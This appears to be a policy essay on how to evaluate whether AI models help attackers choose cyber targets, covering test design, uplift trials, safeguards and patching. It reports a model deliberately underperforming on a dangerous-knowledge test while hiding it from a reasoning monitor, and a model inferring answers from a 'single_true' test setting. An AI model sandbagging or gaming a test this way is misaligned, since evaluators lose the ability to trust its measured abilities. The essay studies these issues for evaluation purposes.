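If a model refuses to rank victims, it will look as if it can't rank them. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63%, but its score rose to 90% when the testers counted refusals as correct. Counting refusals this way makes sense as a worst case for multiple-choice questions, but it has no obvious equivalent for a ranking. Testers would do better to use a version of the model trained not to refuse, as OpenAI does for some of its biology tests.

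The test's design can also reveal the answer. OpenAI is retiring a test in which the model had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target. Some versions of the model noticed the phrase "single_true" in the test's settings and inferred that only one protein was correct. A list of companies could contain similar clues, for example if the testers had collected more information about the companies that attackers had robbed.

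A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor caught Sol almost every time. Astra didn't hide its underperformance when OpenAI told it only that its reasoning was being monitored. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform secretly. This problem affects every test of dangerous abilities, but it may be worse for target choice because a poor ranking looks like an honest mistake and, unlike a broken exploit, leaves no code to examine.

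### Trials of people attacking with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomized trial in which some people attack with AI and others without it. OpenAI has drawn on similar studies in biology, which it calls "wet-lab uplift studies". The cyber part of Astra's system card reports no such trial, and the UK AI Security Institute didn't measure human uplift on Zero Energy.

OpenAI did not allow human help in its expert-supervised tests, although it notes that in most AI-assisted research on flaws, a person suggests ideas, points the model at familiar parts of the program and steers it away from dead ends. Excluding this help is a sensible way to test the Critical conditions, but it provides little evidence of how much a skilled criminal would gain from working with the model.

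A useful trial would have four groups. Two would attack a target that the researchers assigned, one with AI and one without. The other two would choose their own target from a list, again one with AI and one without. If AI helped more when people chose the target, that would be direct evidence that it helps people choose targets.

Such a trial would need a lot of people. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates without and with AI, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

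n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

If AI raised success from 20% to 40%, the researchers would need about 80 people with AI and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Comparing the two gains takes many more participants than measuring one of them. Suppose AI raises success from 20% to 40% when targets are assigned, and from 20% to 60% when people choose their own. To detect the extra 20 points, the trial would need about 157 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 630 in total. For comparison, SaferAI recruited nine experts for its Delphi study.

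Researchers could run the trial with fewer people if each one attacked several networks, with AI on some and without it on others, in random order. But most volunteers aren't criminals, and they may be bad at choosing victims for reasons that wouldn't apply to an experienced gang, so the trial could exaggerate how much AI helps.

### Arguments against testing target choice

Much of the skill involved in choosing victims is ordinary analysis. Judging whether a company could pay a $1 million ransom is a lot like judging whether to lend it $1 million, and a developer can't remove one ability without damaging the other. Developers seem able to hold back some hacking skill. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness at cyber offense partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. It's hard to see how a developer could do the same for reading company accounts.

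Blocking requests would be difficult too. Suppose a million people a day ask a model to analyze companies, and 100 of them are criminals looking for victims. A filter that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would stop 90 criminals and about 10,000 innocent people. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

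The test is still useful, because safeguards can depend on the user as well as the request. OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. If a test showed that help with choosing victims adds a lot of harm, OpenAI could include requests for that help in the wider range without affecting most users. A result showing little added harm would also be useful, because developers could then leave that help unrestricted.

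Others might object that the same skill helps defenders, and it does help them rank flaws. Suppose a company can fix 155 flaws a month and has 1,000 unfixed, of which attackers will use 20. If it picks at random, it will fix about 3 of those 20 in the first month, while a perfect ranking would let it fix all of them. Google makes a broader version of this argument. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model that reaches its cyber threshold, partly because automated defense could offset some of the danger.

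The argument is weaker for victim choice, because a company can't use a ranking of the most profitable victims to fix its own systems. An insurer or a government might still use one to decide whom to help. The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs for flaws, victims and routes, so each kind of target choice needs its own test.

Publishing the results could also help attackers. A list of real companies ranked by how profitable they would be to attack would clearly help them, and a detailed account of which information best predicts who pays might too. A statement that a model ranks victims 20% better than free tools would help them much less. Similarly, OpenAI reported that Astra had broken into a browser but withheld the browser's name and the method. The EU code also lets companies remove sensitive details from the public version of a report while giving regulators a nearly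 complete one. But withholding details prevents outsiders from checking the work, which is already a problem with companies' reports of misuse.

The best argument for keeping the current tests is that the choice of victim matters only if the attack works. A model that can take over hardened networks is dangerous no matter who picks the targets, and people usually picked them in the cases that Anthropic and Google have described. Spies and saboteurs start with a particular target, so for them, testing a model on a cyber range may cover nearly everything important.

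This is less convincing for extortion. Two models could complete the same share of attacks on a cyber range while one finds victims who would lose ten times as much. A gang might also get most of its benefit from a weaker model that picks victims well but can't complete an attack, and present tests would rate that model as safe.

### Safeguards, access rules and patching

If finding flaws is the main danger, it makes sense to restrict the best models and let defenders use them first. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers before extending them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue program. How much this helps depends on how fast organizations install fixes. Jacobs and colleagues cite a median rate of 15.5% of open flaws fixed per month. At that rate, a three-month head start would leave about 60% of flaws unfixed, even if every fix were available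 on the first day. Doubling the rate would leave 33%.

If choosing targets is the main danger, restricting the best models would probably achieve less, because attackers could do much of this with free scores and older models. Developers would have to look for suspicious combinations of requests, such as questions about a company's finances followed by questions about weaknesses in its network. Defenders would benefit more from fixing the right flaws than from fixing all of them slightly faster. Small companies would need more protection, since they could no longer rely on being too unprofitable to attack.

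If the danger lies in completing whole attacks, developers should pay most attention to long tasks that a model carries out alone. OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's work with tools, though it designed this system to catch misbehavior by the model rather than by its users. Faster patching would remove some routes through a network, but detecting intruders would matter more as attacks got longer. If each step had a 10% chance of raising an alarm that someone acted on, an attacker would complete a ten-step attack undetected only about 35% of the time. Astra also did worst at evading detection in Irregular's tests of individual skills, so detection may be where defenders currently have the most to gain.
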